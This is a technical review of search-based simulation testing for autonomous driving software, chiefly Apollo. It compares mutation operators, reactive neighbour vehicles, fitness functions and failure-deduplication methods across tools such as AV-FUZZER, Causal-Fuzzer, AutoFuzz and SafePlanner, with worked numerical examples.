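The oracle divides the map into 2-metre squares and compares the squares that the old and new paths pass through. The ego vehicle passes the test if more than 60% of the squares that either path covers are common to both. Two paths of equal length must therefore share over three quarters of their squares. The comparison ignores timing, so an ego vehicle that stops for ten seconds beside a harmless cone and then continues along the old path still passes the test.

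Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 with perfect perception on six manoeuvres, including turns, a U-turn and simple lane following. They repeated each four-hour run ten times. Across the six manoeuvres, Decictor found an average of 63.9 worse decisions, compared with 35.4 for random insertion within the same safe areas and 16.7 for random insertion without that restriction. In the lane-following scene, Decictor found 9, while seven existing tools designed to find safety violations found none.

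Judging whether a path is worse is partly subjective. Cheng and colleagues reviewed the flagged cases and kept only those on which they all agreed, which left 38.7 of the 63.9. In one case, two obstacles near a junction exit led Apollo to use the adjacent lane. The ego vehicle was 2.1 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, so it would have had about 0.7 metres on each side if the obstacles stood on the lane boundaries. The researchers treat any gap over half a metre as safe, but some careful human drivers would also have changed lanes.

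The causes they identified still look like real weaknesses. In 57% of cases, Apollo either exaggerated the effect of obstacles on the lane boundary or misjudged the space between two parallel ones. In another 12%, it was too cautious about vehicles behind it. A collision oracle would have missed all of these cases.

### Should the newcomer react?

An added car with a fixed path and speed behaves identically in every run, which makes it easy to compare two versions of the driving software. But the encounter it was meant to create may never happen. Suppose an oncoming car starts 50 metres from a junction at 10 m/s, timed to meet an ego vehicle that turns left after five seconds. If the ego vehicle turns after seven seconds instead, the other car is already 20 metres past the junction. The run counts as a pass, although the software was never tested on the conflict.

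*Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adjusting neighbours during the run. The system can change a neighbour's speed, give it a new route, or assign its role to a better-placed car. In the left-turn example, it could slow the oncoming car to about 7 m/s so that the two still meet. The researchers also record separately whether the intended encounter took place and whether the ego vehicle then failed.

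In tests on six kinds of encounter, with three tries each, their system produced the intended encounter every time. A scripted baseline did so in an average of 10 out of 18 tries, and in only one in three for cut-ins. A tester who uses fixed paths should therefore at least check that the cars met before counting a pass. Adjusted neighbours also have drawbacks. Because the system keeps steering the scene towards a possible collision, a failure shows how the software copes with a car whose timing is unusually bad, and two software versions may no longer be tested against the same motion.

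Other reactive neighbours try to avoid collisions. As *Driving is a Game* (2025) explains, cars that use the Intelligent Driver Model adjust only their speed along the centre of a lane, so they can brake for the ego vehicle but not steer around it. In one junction scene from *nuPlan-R* (2025), a rule-based car of this kind always forced its way through, while one trained on recorded driving gave way. Rule-based neighbours can evidently lower the score of good driving. On the benchmark's random set of scenes, a replay of the human expert's driving scored 76 with them and 94 with the learned neighbours.

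Learned neighbours also need testing, and *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) measured how they respond when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. All the learned models caused far fewer collisions than log replay, but the ones that imitated recorded motion best did not always react best. For example, the model CTG matched recordings more closely than MTR but had more collisions with the ego vehicle.

For pedestrians, a reactive model has to decide when they step into the road. In AETHER, Li and colleagues set the chance of this during a short time Δt to

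1 − exp(−λΔt),

where λ depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is giving way, how long the pedestrian has waited, and a few other factors. If λ is 0.5 per second, the chance in any tenth of a second is about 5%. The researchers fitted most of the formula to recorded crossings, but there were few recordings of vehicles giving way, so they set that term by assumption. It is also the term that governs how pedestrians respond to a polite ego vehicle, which makes results on yielding less certain.

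Cavaleri and colleagues go furthest by running a separate copy of the driving software in every vehicle that their tool, EVITA, adds. In their example, the ego vehicle avoids a preprogrammed car but collides with an autonomous vehicle that has the same starting point and goal as that car. The two autonomous vehicles change their plans in response to each other, and the new plans conflict. EVITA searches for scenes that cause many different changes of plan with as few vehicles as possible.

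On an urban map with two to five copies of Apollo, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest produced 30 of 4 kinds. The researchers define a kind by the point, speed and angle of impact. Both methods use autonomous neighbours, so this result supports EVITA's way of searching. It does not show how many of the collisions would have gone undetected in tests with a scripted car. The main evidence on that question is the single example.

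When the software under test also drives the added cars, the tester can't blame a crude script for a collision between vehicles. These tests are especially relevant to places where many robotaxis from one company share the road. They are less informative about human traffic, because copies of the same software behave alike. For example, two copies of cautious software might both wait at a junction where a human driver would go.

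A tester can also mix behaviours in one scene. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a trained model to steer one adversary towards the ego vehicle, while the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and road users outside vehicles repeat their recorded motion. This concentrates the danger in one car and lets the traffic behind it brake normally. But replayed pedestrians can't react, so the tester has to check which road user was involved in each collision.

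## How is a neighbour's acceleration changed, and when does that cause a collision?

A tester can also keep the same road users and change only how fast one of them drives. The neighbour follows the same route but reaches each point earlier or later. It may then meet the ego vehicle at a place they passed through seconds apart in the seed scenario.

### From a speed edit to a new position

A speed profile v(τ) gives a neighbour's speed at each time τ. A speed operator adds an offset δ to one stretch of the profile, then clips the result so that the neighbour neither reverses nor exceeds a top speed v_max:

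v′(τ) = min(v_max, max(0, v(τ) + δ)).

The simulator also needs positions, which come from integrating the new speeds:

s′(τ) = s(0) + ∫₀^τ v′(u) du.

Adding 2 m/s to the neighbour's speed for three seconds puts it 6 metres ahead of where it was in the seed, and it keeps that lead for the rest of the run. An acceleration operator adds its offset to the neighbour's acceleration instead, so the lead keeps growing after the offset ends. After three seconds of an extra 2 m/s², the neighbour is 9 metres ahead and 6 m/s faster, and it gains another 6 metres every second until something slows it. Early edits therefore matter much more than late ones. Over the ten seconds before a junction, one second of this extra acceleration puts the neighbour 19 metres ahead if it is applied at the start, but only 1 metre ahead if it is applied at the end.

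Clipping a neighbour's speed to the road's limit can make an edit smaller than the specified offset. If the limit is 15 m/s, a neighbour at 14 m/s gains only 1 m/s from an offset of 3 m/s. Capping speed also doesn't ensure that the motion is physically possible. If a car's speeds at one-second intervals are 20, 14 and 20 m/s, each may be legal, but the car has to brake at 6 m/s² and then accelerate at 6 m/s². Ordinary brakes can manage that deceleration, but most cars can't accelerate that fast, which would mean going from rest to 100 km/h in 4.6 seconds.

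Chen and colleagues limit only speed. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) also limits a neighbour's braking and acceleration, both to 8 m/s², to match Apollo's configuration. That limit is about right for braking on a dry road, but for acceleration it is at the level of a supercar. Separate limits for acceleration and braking would be better.

### More acceleration is not always more dangerous

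Suppose two lanes merge. The ego vehicle is 60 metres from the merge point at a steady 15 m/s, so it arrives after 4.0 seconds. A neighbour in the other lane is 50 metres away at 10 m/s and arrives after 5.0 seconds. If the tester gives the neighbour a constant acceleration a, its arrival time is

t = (√(10² + 2 × 50a) − 10) / a.

The table shows five choices of a. The last column assumes that both cars are 4.5 metres long and neither reacts to the other. Contact means that one car reaches the merge point while the other is still on it.

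| Neighbour's acceleration | Arrival time | Time between arrivals | Neighbour's position when the ego vehicle arrives | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 m/s² | 5.9 s | 1.9 s | 14 m short | No |
| 0 (seed) | 5.0 s | 1.0 s | 10 m short | No |
| +1 m/s² | 4.1 s | 0.1 s | 2 m short | Yes |
| +2 m/s² | 3.7 s | 0.3 s | 6 m past | No |
| +4 m/s² | 3.1 s | 0.9 s | 22 m past | No |

The vehicles collide only if the neighbour's acceleration is between about 0.8 and 1.8 m/s². Below that range, the neighbour moves in behind the ego vehicle, and above it, the neighbour has cleared the area before the ego vehicle arrives. A tester who tried −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 m/s² would record five passes and might conclude that the scene was safe. Values drawn uniformly at random between −4 and 4 m/s² would fall in the collision range only about 13% of the time.

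Clipping can move the edges of the band. If the tester caps the neighbour's speed at 15 m/s, the +2 neighbour reaches the merge point slightly later, at 3.75 seconds. When the ego vehicle gets there, the neighbour is only 3.75 metres past the point, less than its own length, so a near miss becomes a collision.

The ego vehicle's response also shifts the band of dangerous accelerations. Suppose it detects the neighbour and slows at a gentle 1 m/s² until it reaches the merge point, which now takes 4.8 seconds. The band becomes about −0.1 to +0.6 m/s², so the neighbour accelerating at +1 m/s² passes safely in front, but the unmodified neighbour now causes a collision. A real planner would keep adjusting its speed, so its results would be less tidy, but the tester still can't work out the most dangerous edit from the seed without running the driving software.

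Passing at the worst value also does not guarantee passing at the others. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call an autopilot rational if passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones. They call its control policy determinate if passing a manoeuvre from one state implies passing it from every intermediate state. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy these properties. An ego vehicle that copes with a neighbour accelerating at 1.25 m/s², which arrives at the same moment as it does, may therefore still fail at 0.9 m/s², for instance because it plans to go first and then switches to yielding.

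Slow neighbours can also be dangerous because the driving system may ignore them. In tests of Apollo 8.0, Lu and colleagues sorted the collisions that the ego vehicle caused into 12 patterns. In four of them, Apollo tagged a slow-moving neighbour "Ignored" and drove into it. Three of these involved an oncoming car turning slowly at a junction. In the fourth, the ego vehicle turned right into traffic and misjudged a slow car that was following a fast one. An operator that only made neighbours faster would be unlikely to produce any of these collisions.

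### Searching for conflicts first

Chen and colleagues use the time between arrivals at a shared location as a target for their search. They call the location the conflict space and the time between arrivals the conflict time, Δt. They count a Δt of up to 3 seconds as a conflict. If Δt is more than 3 seconds but no more than 15, they call it a spatial conflict, since the paths meet but the arrivals are too far apart in time.

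All five rows of the merge table are conflicts by this definition, although only one ends in contact. The definition is deliberately loose because conflicts are far more common than near-collisions, so a search can collect many kinds of conflict before trying to turn any of them into a collision. A search that scores scenes by distance, as AV-FUZZER's does, tends to keep finding the same kind of near miss.

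The first stage of the method is a genetic algorithm, which starts from random scenarios, repeatedly alters and recombines them, and favours those with the most conflicts. A single neighbour can contribute several conflicts, at different places and times. Two scenarios can exchange neighbours. The algorithm edits a neighbour that has spatial conflicts by targeting one of them. If a neighbour's path doesn't meet the ego vehicle's anywhere within these limits, the algorithm gives it a new speed or manoeuvre in one randomly chosen second. After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to the second stage.

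The second stage makes smaller edits to that one scenario for another five rounds. In each edit, the tool has a 50% chance of choosing the conflict with the shortest conflict time, and otherwise picks one at random. If no collision results, it scores the N remaining conflicts with

F = (1/N) Σ(3 − Δtᵢ) + (3 − Δt_min),

where Δt_min is the shortest conflict time. The highest-scoring variant becomes the starting point for the next round. In the merge example there is only one conflict, so the seed scores 4.0, the +4 neighbour 4.2 and the +2 neighbour 5.3. The score thus rises towards the dangerous band. It has one odd property, because the first term is an average. If the seed had a second conflict with a conflict time of 2.5 seconds, its score would fall from 4.0 to 3.25, although nothing about the merge had become safer.

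When the scenarios grow too similar, the tool starts again from new random ones.

### Which edit applies when

Five operators change the neighbour's speed. In the table, t is the time at which the neighbour reaches the conflict space.

| Operator | Change in speed | Stretch of the profile | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | +1 m/s | Start of the scenario to t | Spatial conflict, ego vehicle arrives first |
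| Long deceleration | −1 m/s | Start of the scenario to t | Spatial conflict, neighbour arrives first |
| Acceleration | +0 to 3 m/s | t − Δt to t | Conflict on different paths, ego vehicle arrives first |
| Deceleration | −0 to 2 m/s | t − Δt to t | Conflict, neighbour arrives first or is ahead in the same lane |
| Brake | −2 to 6 m/s | t − 1 second to t | Same as for deceleration |

For vehicles on different paths, each operator delays a neighbour that arrives too early and speeds up one that arrives too late. In the same lane, a neighbour that speeds up behind the ego vehicle would run into it, so the tool edits only neighbours that are ahead, and only by slowing them. This removes one obvious source of collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause. Chen and colleagues treat merging, crossing and head-on conflicts alike, and suggest that separate operators for each might find more kinds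 of collision.

The long operators work because a small change has time to add up. Suppose the neighbour in the merge example started 100 metres away instead of 50. It would arrive after 10 seconds, 6 seconds behind the ego vehicle. One long acceleration cuts the difference to 5.1 seconds. After five, the neighbour drives at 15 m/s and arrives 2.7 seconds behind, which is close enough in time to turn the spatial conflict into a conflict.

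The short acceleration has much less time to take effect. In the original merge scene, t is 5.0 seconds and Δt is 1.0, so the edit begins at 4.0 seconds, when the ego vehicle reaches the merge point and the neighbour is still 10 metres from it. Even with the full 3 m/s added, the neighbour arrives at 4.8 seconds, but it would have to arrive by 4.3 to make contact. Repeating the edit doesn't help at any normal speed, since it always starts too late. Adding a steady 2 m/s over the whole approach would have been enough, but under the rule, long edits apply only to spatial conflicts. This calculation assumes that the ego vehicle keeps a constant speed. In an actual run it may slow down or pause, which gives a late edit more chance of causing a collision.

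### Single edits and grouped manoeuvres

Some dangerous behaviour, such as a neighbour cutting in and braking straight afterwards, requires several edits at the right moments. In a 20-second scenario stored second by second, an edit that randomly picks a second and one of the two other manoeuvres has a 1-in-40 chance of producing a particular lane change. The next edit then has a 1-in-20 chance of changing the speed in the right second.

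*MOSAT* (2022) avoids this problem by grouping basic manoeuvres into "motif patterns", which are sequences likely to challenge the driving software. It builds scenarios from both single manoeuvres and these patterns, and it exposed 11 distinct types of safety violation in Apollo. Grouping should help a search find familiar dangers quickly, but the patterns may not include the unusual sequences that some collisions require.

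### How the two-stage method performed

Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator. They ran each method three times, with 1,600 search steps per run, and the table gives the averages. For the comparison with AV-FUZZER and MOSAT, they placed the ego vehicle and two neighbours on the longest straight road of a San Francisco map. For the comparison with LeGEND, which uses a language model to turn accident reports into scenarios, they used the whole map. Their own method started there with an ego vehicle at a random location and three neighbours around it.

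| Setting | Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to first collision | Steps to find all its types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Two-stage method | 310 | 11 | 12 | 1,045 |
| Straight road | AV-FUZZER | 302 | 5 | 13 | 699 |
| Straight road | MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 | 802 |
| Whole map | Two-stage method | 178 | 13 | 20 | 1,333 |
| Whole map | LeGEND | 110 | 11 | 11 | 1,356 |

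The two-stage method found almost the same number of collisions as AV-FUZZER but twice as many types, which is good evidence that looking for conflicts broadens the search. Its lead over MOSAT is less secure, because its three runs found 9, 12 and 11 types and MOSAT's best run found 10. MOSAT also reached its first collision soonest, as one would expect from grouped manoeuvres, and then levelled off. On the whole map, LeGEND started faster but found fewer types than the two-stage method did in any of its runs. Chen and colleagues note that LeGEND might do better with more varied accident reports.

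The researchers sorted the collisions into types using their own judgement of the vehicles' paths and actions, without a numerical rule, so another team might divide the same collisions into 8 types or 15.

Three of the types appeared around step 1,200 of one run, all from a single parent scenario. In the parent, a neighbour changed lanes and then went straight, which created conflicts with the ego vehicle at several places. Edits at different moments produced different collisions, so the timing of an edit can evidently matter as much as its size. In one collision, the neighbour began to merge and then turned back, and the ego vehicle failed to slow down in time. In another, the neighbour moved around a stopped car but remained slower than the ego vehicle, which hit it. In the third, the ego vehicle sideswiped a neighbour that was straddling the centre line.

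To see which parts of the method mattered, Chen and colleagues ran two reduced versions on the straight road. The first skipped the conflict search and applied the second stage's targeted operators to random scenarios. It found 197 collisions of 7 types, compared with 310 of 11 types for the full method. The second also replaced the targeted operators with random changes of speed and manoeuvre, and found 123 collisions of 4 types. During the search, the average number of conflicts per scenario rose from 3 to 12 in the full method and from 3 to 5 in the version without the conflict search.

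Both parts seem to help, but it is not entirely clear why. Skipping the first stage removes the exchange of neighbours, the long operators and the selection by number of conflicts, and any of these could account for the extra collisions. The researchers also did not test the conflict search with random edits in the second stage. That version might have performed nearly as well as the full method, or it might have shown that a scene full of conflicts is of little use without operators designed for them.

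The totals measure how productive the searches were. On the straight road, about one run in five ended in a collision, but that share doesn't measure how often Apollo would crash in ordinary traffic, because the search kept generating new scenarios from the most dangerous ones. The 310 collisions also don't represent 310 separate faults, because many came from the same parent scenarios and differ only slightly.

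The software and simulator were also old by the time the results appeared in 2026. Apollo had reached version 10.0 in December 2024 (Gopal, 2024, *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0*). LG suspended active development of the simulator at the start of 2022, and its last release needed an online service to download maps and vehicles. Anyone repeating the experiment today would need a modified local copy. The comparison between search methods may well carry over to newer systems, though the same collisions may not occur in them.

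### Choosing the speed during the run

All these operators fix the neighbour's speeds before the simulation starts, so the ego vehicle can disrupt the intended timing by slowing down. DynNPC, by Lu and colleagues, instead plans each neighbour's speed during the run, using a graph of distance along the neighbour's path against time. Its motion is a curve whose slope is the neighbour's speed. The ego vehicle appears as a block covering the part of the path it will occupy and the times when it will be there.

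In the merge example, the block starts at 4.0 seconds and 50 metres. The neighbour then has three options:

- Pass below the block, arriving after the ego vehicle has gone, as at −0.5 m/s².
- Go through the block, as at +1 m/s².
- Pass above it, arriving first, as at +2 or +4 m/s².

Lu and colleagues call these the yielding, adversarial and overtaking strategies. A genetic algorithm chooses the strategy and the starting position and speed, and the tool calculates the rest during the run. This makes the narrow band much easier to hit, since the tester asks for a curve through the block instead of guessing an acceleration. However, the tool assumes that the ego vehicle will hold its current speed when it draws the block, and a neighbour finishes one manoeuvre before planning the next. If the ego vehicle brakes halfway through, the neighbour may still miss it.

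Neighbours must obey traffic lights and speed limits. A neighbour that accelerates behind the ego vehicle in the same lane may not exceed the ego vehicle's speed. By default, a neighbour may brake in front of the ego vehicle or change lanes only when it is at least 30 metres away from the ego vehicle.

In 12-hour tests of Apollo 8.0 on a straight road, DynNPC recorded an average of 190 violations, including collisions, crossed lane markings and failures to arrive. The researchers attributed 81% of them to the ego vehicle. AV-FUZZER recorded 246 violations, but the researchers attributed only 15% of those to the ego vehicle. This is another reason to be careful with raw collision counts, including the 302 that AV-FUZZER produced in the tests of Apollo 7.0.

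Some of DynNPC's remaining false alarms come from lane changes that obey the 30-metre rule but still leave the ego vehicle too little time. Whether a gap is long enough depends on the difference in speed, as it does when a car is added ahead of the ego vehicle, so a limit on required deceleration would work better than a fixed distance.

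## How does a tester choose which mutation to try next?

Choosing mutations at random is simplest, but it wastes a lot of simulation time. In the merge example, a random acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s² had about a 1 in 8 chance of causing a collision. If a failure depends on three such values at once, say the accelerations of two neighbours and the moment of a lane change, the chance falls to 1 in 512. At AV-FUZZER's average of 3.6 minutes per run, a tester would wait about 31 hours for one failure.

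Random testing also ignores how close each passing run came to failure. Accelerations of 4 and 2 m/s² both avoided contact, but the cars came closer at 2. A tester who compares the distances would try a lower value next, and at 1 m/s² the cars collide. A fitness function gives each run a score for how close it came to failure, such as the distance between the cars. The search runs a batch of scenarios, scores them, keeps those that came closest to failure, mutates them and repeats.

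### Safety potential

Distance alone is a crude score because it ignores speed. For AV-FUZZER, Li and colleagues used a quantity they call safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop.

Here d_safe is the furthest the ego vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration. Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 metres behind a stationary car and can brake comfortably at 3 m/s². At 5 m/s it needs 4.2 metres to stop, so δ is 5.8 metres. At 10 m/s it needs 16.7 metres, so δ is −6.7 metres. The ego vehicle could still stop in 6.3 metres by braking hard at 8 m/s², so a negative δ is a warning and not yet a failure.

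AV-FUZZER calculates safety potential four times a second, both along and across the direction of travel. A run's score is the lowest value calculated during it, and a lower score means more danger.

### How AV-FUZZER searches

The tool starts with a small set of random scenarios, each a timed list of manoeuvres for every neighbour. It then repeats three steps:

1. With probability 0.4, swap a neighbour between two scenarios.
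2. With probability 0.3, replace one manoeuvre with another permitted one, such as a lane change or a new target speed between 0 and 41 m/s.
3. Run the new scenarios and draw the next set from them at random, giving the more dangerous ones a better chance.

Some harmless scenarios survive the draw. This is deliberate, since one of their neighbours may become dangerous after a swap.

Li and colleagues illustrate the search with a car that overtakes the ego vehicle and leaves little space in front of it. A mutation that speeds up the car widens the gap and raises the safety potential, so the search will probably drop that variant. Slowing the car gives the ego vehicle less room and time to react, which lowers the safety potential and makes the variant likely to be kept and mutated again. The tester therefore doesn't have to know in advance that slowing the car is the dangerous change.

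When the genetic algorithm finds a very dangerous scenario, it pauses for a local search. The tool fills a new population with copies of that scenario and mutates them at twice the usual rate for five generations. The best result then replaces the original. The paper reports that this step changes the average time per violation by a factor of 1.8, although it states the direction of the change backwards.

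The search can also get stuck. If scores are no better than the average of the last five generations, AV-FUZZER generates 1,000 random candidates and restarts from those least like anything it has already tried. It measures similarity by comparing the neighbouring vehicles' planned positions second by second, which requires no simulation.

### What it found in Apollo

In ten hours on a freeway and ten in a city, AV-FUZZER found 13 violations in Apollo 3.5, while random fuzzing found 1. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances that lead to failure, found 5 in the same time. AV-FUZZER's lead over random fuzzing is unlikely to be luck, but the evidence that it beats adaptive stress testing is weaker, especially as the researchers report no repeat runs.

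They sorted the 13 scenarios into five types:

1. A neighbour speeds past, cuts in and slows down. Apollo doesn't anticipate the cut-in and hits the car from behind.
2. Apollo plans one long curve around two slow cars. The first car speeds up, but Apollo keeps to its plan, drives between two lanes and hits the second.
3. A slow car drifts in from the next lane, and Apollo reacts too late or tries to overtake across its path.
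4. The car ahead runs into a stationary car and stops dead. Apollo begins to brake 7.3 metres away at 41 km/h, when it needs at least 8.75 metres to stop.
5. Apollo's perception module mistakes two cars side by side for a single car in the next lane, and Apollo hits the other one.

The researchers considered all of these avoidable, for example by braking earlier. Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, had reported a real accident in California much like the first type.

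Li and colleagues then let the search continue to 200 hours. The total rose to 59 violations, but all were variants of the same five types, which they took as a sign of saturation. The search had probably found all the types of failure it could, but Apollo could still have had other kinds of weakness.

### Which neighbour should change?

AV-FUZZER randomly picks which neighbouring car to change, so many of its runs change cars that the ego vehicle would never have responded to. Causal-Fuzzer, the tool in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead favours the cars with the most influence on the ego vehicle.

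The tool divides the area within 50 metres of the ego vehicle into 32 zones. At every time step it records which zones contain a neighbour, what the ego vehicle is doing (accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or holding steady), and whether a collision has occurred. It then fits a model in which each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that influence it, plus noise:

x_i = Σ w_ij x_j + e_i.

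The effect of a zone is the sum of the weights on its outgoing links. In the paper's example, weights of 0.54, 0.09 and 0.11 give a zone an effect of 0.74. A neighbour's effect, E_k, is the effect of the zones it occupied, averaged over the run.

To produce a mutant, the tool mutates the scenario at random half the time. Otherwise it goes through the neighbours one by one and changes neighbour k with probability

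E_k / (E_1 + … + E_n).

In one scene, an oncoming car had an effect of 0.04 and a car in the adjacent lane had an effect of 0.73. Each car's chance of being changed was its share of the total effect, so the oncoming car had a 5% chance and the adjacent car 95%. The published algorithm makes a separate draw for each neighbour. With two equally influential cars, a quarter of these mutants would have neither car changed and so be identical to their seed.

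The researchers tested Apollo 7.0 in four road situations, running each method twice for ten hours in each situation. Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 violations per run, compared with 42.4 for DoppelTest, 36.4 for AV-FUZZER and 7.5 for random testing. It also found 12.9 distinct combinations of scene, action and violation, while the best alternative found 6.8.

Choosing the right neighbour seems to account for much of the gain. Replacing that choice with random mutation reduced the results to 52.6 violations and 7.9 combinations. Removing the feedback that rewards new causal patterns reduced them less, to 71.8 violations and 11.0 combinations. The smaller drop is reassuring because it suggests that the gain doesn't come mainly from rewarding the same combinations used to measure success.

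These results still need caution because there were only two runs per situation, and the violations include collisions that neighbours caused. The method also helps less when every neighbour affects the ego vehicle. On a one-way road where this was the case, Causal-Fuzzer needed 69 scenarios to reach its first failure, while AV-FUZZER needed only 27.

The estimated effects come from patterns in recorded runs, so they may not be causal. The tester could check more directly by removing a neighbour, rerunning the scene and seeing whether the ego vehicle drives differently. This requires one extra simulation per neighbour, which may be worthwhile for a seed the tester plans to mutate hundreds of times.

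### Learning from earlier runs

Another approach is to predict which mutated scenarios will cause failures before simulating them. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) describes a tool called AutoFuzz that does this. After each generation, AutoFuzz trains a small neural network on all previous runs to estimate from a scenario's parameters how likely it is to produce a violation. It ranks new candidates by this estimate and simulates only the most promising. A simulation took about 40 seconds, while generating a whole batch of candidates took about 10, so discarding poor candidates saved time.

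AutoFuzz also uses the network to improve candidates whose estimates are low. It changes their parameters in small steps in the direction that raises f(x) fastest:

x′ = x + λ∇f(x),

where λ sets the step size. If the network has learned that a slower lead car makes a violation more likely, for example, this step slows the lead car. The tool keeps the result within the permitted ranges, and stops when the estimate passes 0.9 or the scenario becomes too similar to a known violation.

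In four road situations in the CARLA simulator, AutoFuzz found 10 to 39% more unique violations than the next-best method. On Apollo 6.0, which is now several versions old, it averaged 76 unique violations in 240 simulations, compared with 16 for AV-FUZZER.

Learned guidance doesn't always beat random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier study that had reported such an advantage and could not confirm it. A learning agent redesigned to suit the problem better did outperform random testing. A tester should therefore run a random baseline on their own system before trusting a more elaborate search.

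### Using the planner's own code

All the methods so far treat the driving software as a black box. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the code of Apollo 7.0's planner, which assigns every moment of driving to one of 14 situations, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. The researchers extracted 80 possible transitions between these situations, 30 of which they could test with their maps. They combined these 30 with 32 ways a neighbour might move near the ego vehicle, which gave 712 seeds. A genetic algorithm then varied the neighbour's position, manoeuvre and starting speed.

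Its fitness score combines the average distance to the neighbour, the average distance from the lane centre and the average difference in heading from the lane. Averages can hide a brief near miss. If the neighbour stays 30 metres away for 19 seconds and comes within 1 metre for one second, the average is 28.6 metres, so a neighbour that stays 25 metres away throughout would look more dangerous. AV-FUZZER avoids this by using the lowest value in the run.

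The starting seeds may matter more than the score. In a nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found 10 distinct bugs and random testing found 4. A version of SafePlanner without the systematic seeds found 7, as did a version without the genetic algorithm.

Some of the bugs had little to do with traffic. Apollo allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were less than 3.8 metres apart. Two lanes on the test map were 3.88 metres apart, so the ego vehicle could not reach its destination and stopped. A search that rewards closeness to a collision would be unlikely to find this bug. Access to the code also helped the researchers patch four of the faults they found, and the failures disappeared with no apparent side effects.

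| Method | What guides the search | What the tester needs from the driving software |
|---|---|---|
| AV-FUZZER | Lowest safety potential in each run | The ego vehicle's motion and braking ability |
| Causal-Fuzzer | Estimated effect of each neighbour, plus novelty | The ego vehicle's motion, including acceleration and heading |
| AutoFuzz | A network trained on earlier runs | Results from a few hundred runs |
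| SafePlanner | Transitions in the planner's code, plus a driving score | Source code and internal messages |

A tester can use the first three on almost any system that runs in a simulator. SafePlanner's list of transitions applies to one version of Apollo, and someone has to extract it by hand. A planner that is a single neural network has no such list.

### Many copies of one failure

Searches that reward closeness to collision keep finding similar failures because the descendants of a high-scoring scenario fill the population, and most of them fail in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the collisions AV-FUZZER found fell into groups that shared parent scenarios, and each group contained only one type of collision.

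Zhong and colleagues saw the same problem when they compared AV-FUZZER with AutoFuzz. In one scene, the ego vehicle turned right behind a slow car that hid a pedestrian. The ego vehicle hit the pedestrian when the lead car started at 3 m/s, but not at 2 or 4 m/s. AV-FUZZER never found this collision because it kept returning to crashes with the lead car. The researchers attribute this to its local search, which starts from copies of a single scenario, and to its restarts, which choose candidates that differ from past scenarios but may closely resemble one another.

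Variety alone does not ensure that a tester finds many violations. On a straight two-way road, random testing covered 181 combinations of scene and ego-vehicle action but found only 7 violations, while Causal-Fuzzer covered 156 combinations and found 110 violations. Most newer methods therefore reward both danger and novelty. Causal-Fuzzer keeps every failing mutant and some passing ones that are both new and more dangerous than their parents. Cavaleri and colleagues' EVITA also rewards difference from earlier scenarios, and conflict-based search prioritizes variety.

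A tester can also return to runs that passed, as Foresee does. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* applied Foresee to scenarios where DriveFuzz had found no failure. Foresee found 31 failures in addition to DriveFuzz's 33 for InterFuser, and 17 in addition to DriveFuzz's 37 for Transfuser. This shows that DriveFuzz had missed nearby failures, but it doesn't show that Foresee is more efficient, because the extra runs took extra time.

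A search can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) trained an adversarial car to cause collisions in a simple two-dimensional highway simulator. They then replayed its actions from different starting positions and speeds, chosen either by a genetic algorithm or at random. For one of the two ego controllers, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random choice but only slightly more distinct groups of failures, and the difference in groups was not statistically significant.

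Near-copies of the same collision do little to help an engineer find new faults, but they are useful for training. Zhong and colleagues retrained a learned driving system with data from 100 failing scenarios in each of four road situations, then tested it on 100 others that it had failed before retraining. It passed between 75 and 100 of them, depending on the situation.

### Why counts of unique failures differ

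To remove duplicate failures, researchers need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. AutoFuzz counts two violations of the same kind as unique if a set share of the scenario's changeable input values differ by more than a set margin. In 300 simulations, it found 169 unique violations when half the values had to differ by at least 10% of their range, and 35 when the margin was 20%. It found none when three quarters of the values had to differ by 10%, because it could no longer generate scenarios that were different enough.

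A tester who compares scenarios by their inputs can also count one fault many times. Half of the input values might describe things that did not affect the collision, such as the weather, the colour of a car and a distant pedestrian, so two scenarios can look different even when the same fault caused both collisions.

Humeniuk and colleagues group failures by the sequence of events that led to them. They first remove near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps before impact. They then translate each remaining failure into a sequence such as "the adversary cuts in, then brakes, then the cars collide". The distance between two sequences is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and an algorithm groups sequences that are close together. Using event sequences makes the groups easier to interpret,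 but timing can distort the distances. Waiting three steps longer before braking counts as three insertions, whereas replacing the cut-in with a different manoeuvre may count as only one substitution.

The SafePlanner paper groups failures by cause, first sorting them into cases using Apollo's internal messages, then merging cases traced to the same software fault. The table shows how much each grouping reduces the count.

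| Method | Failures before grouping | Groups | Basis for grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-FUZZER | 59 | 5 | The cars' motion and the suspected weakness |
| Dynasto | About 200 per controller, after removing near-duplicates | About 12 per controller | Order of events |
| SafePlanner | 520 | 156, then 15 | Internal messages, then the fault in the software |

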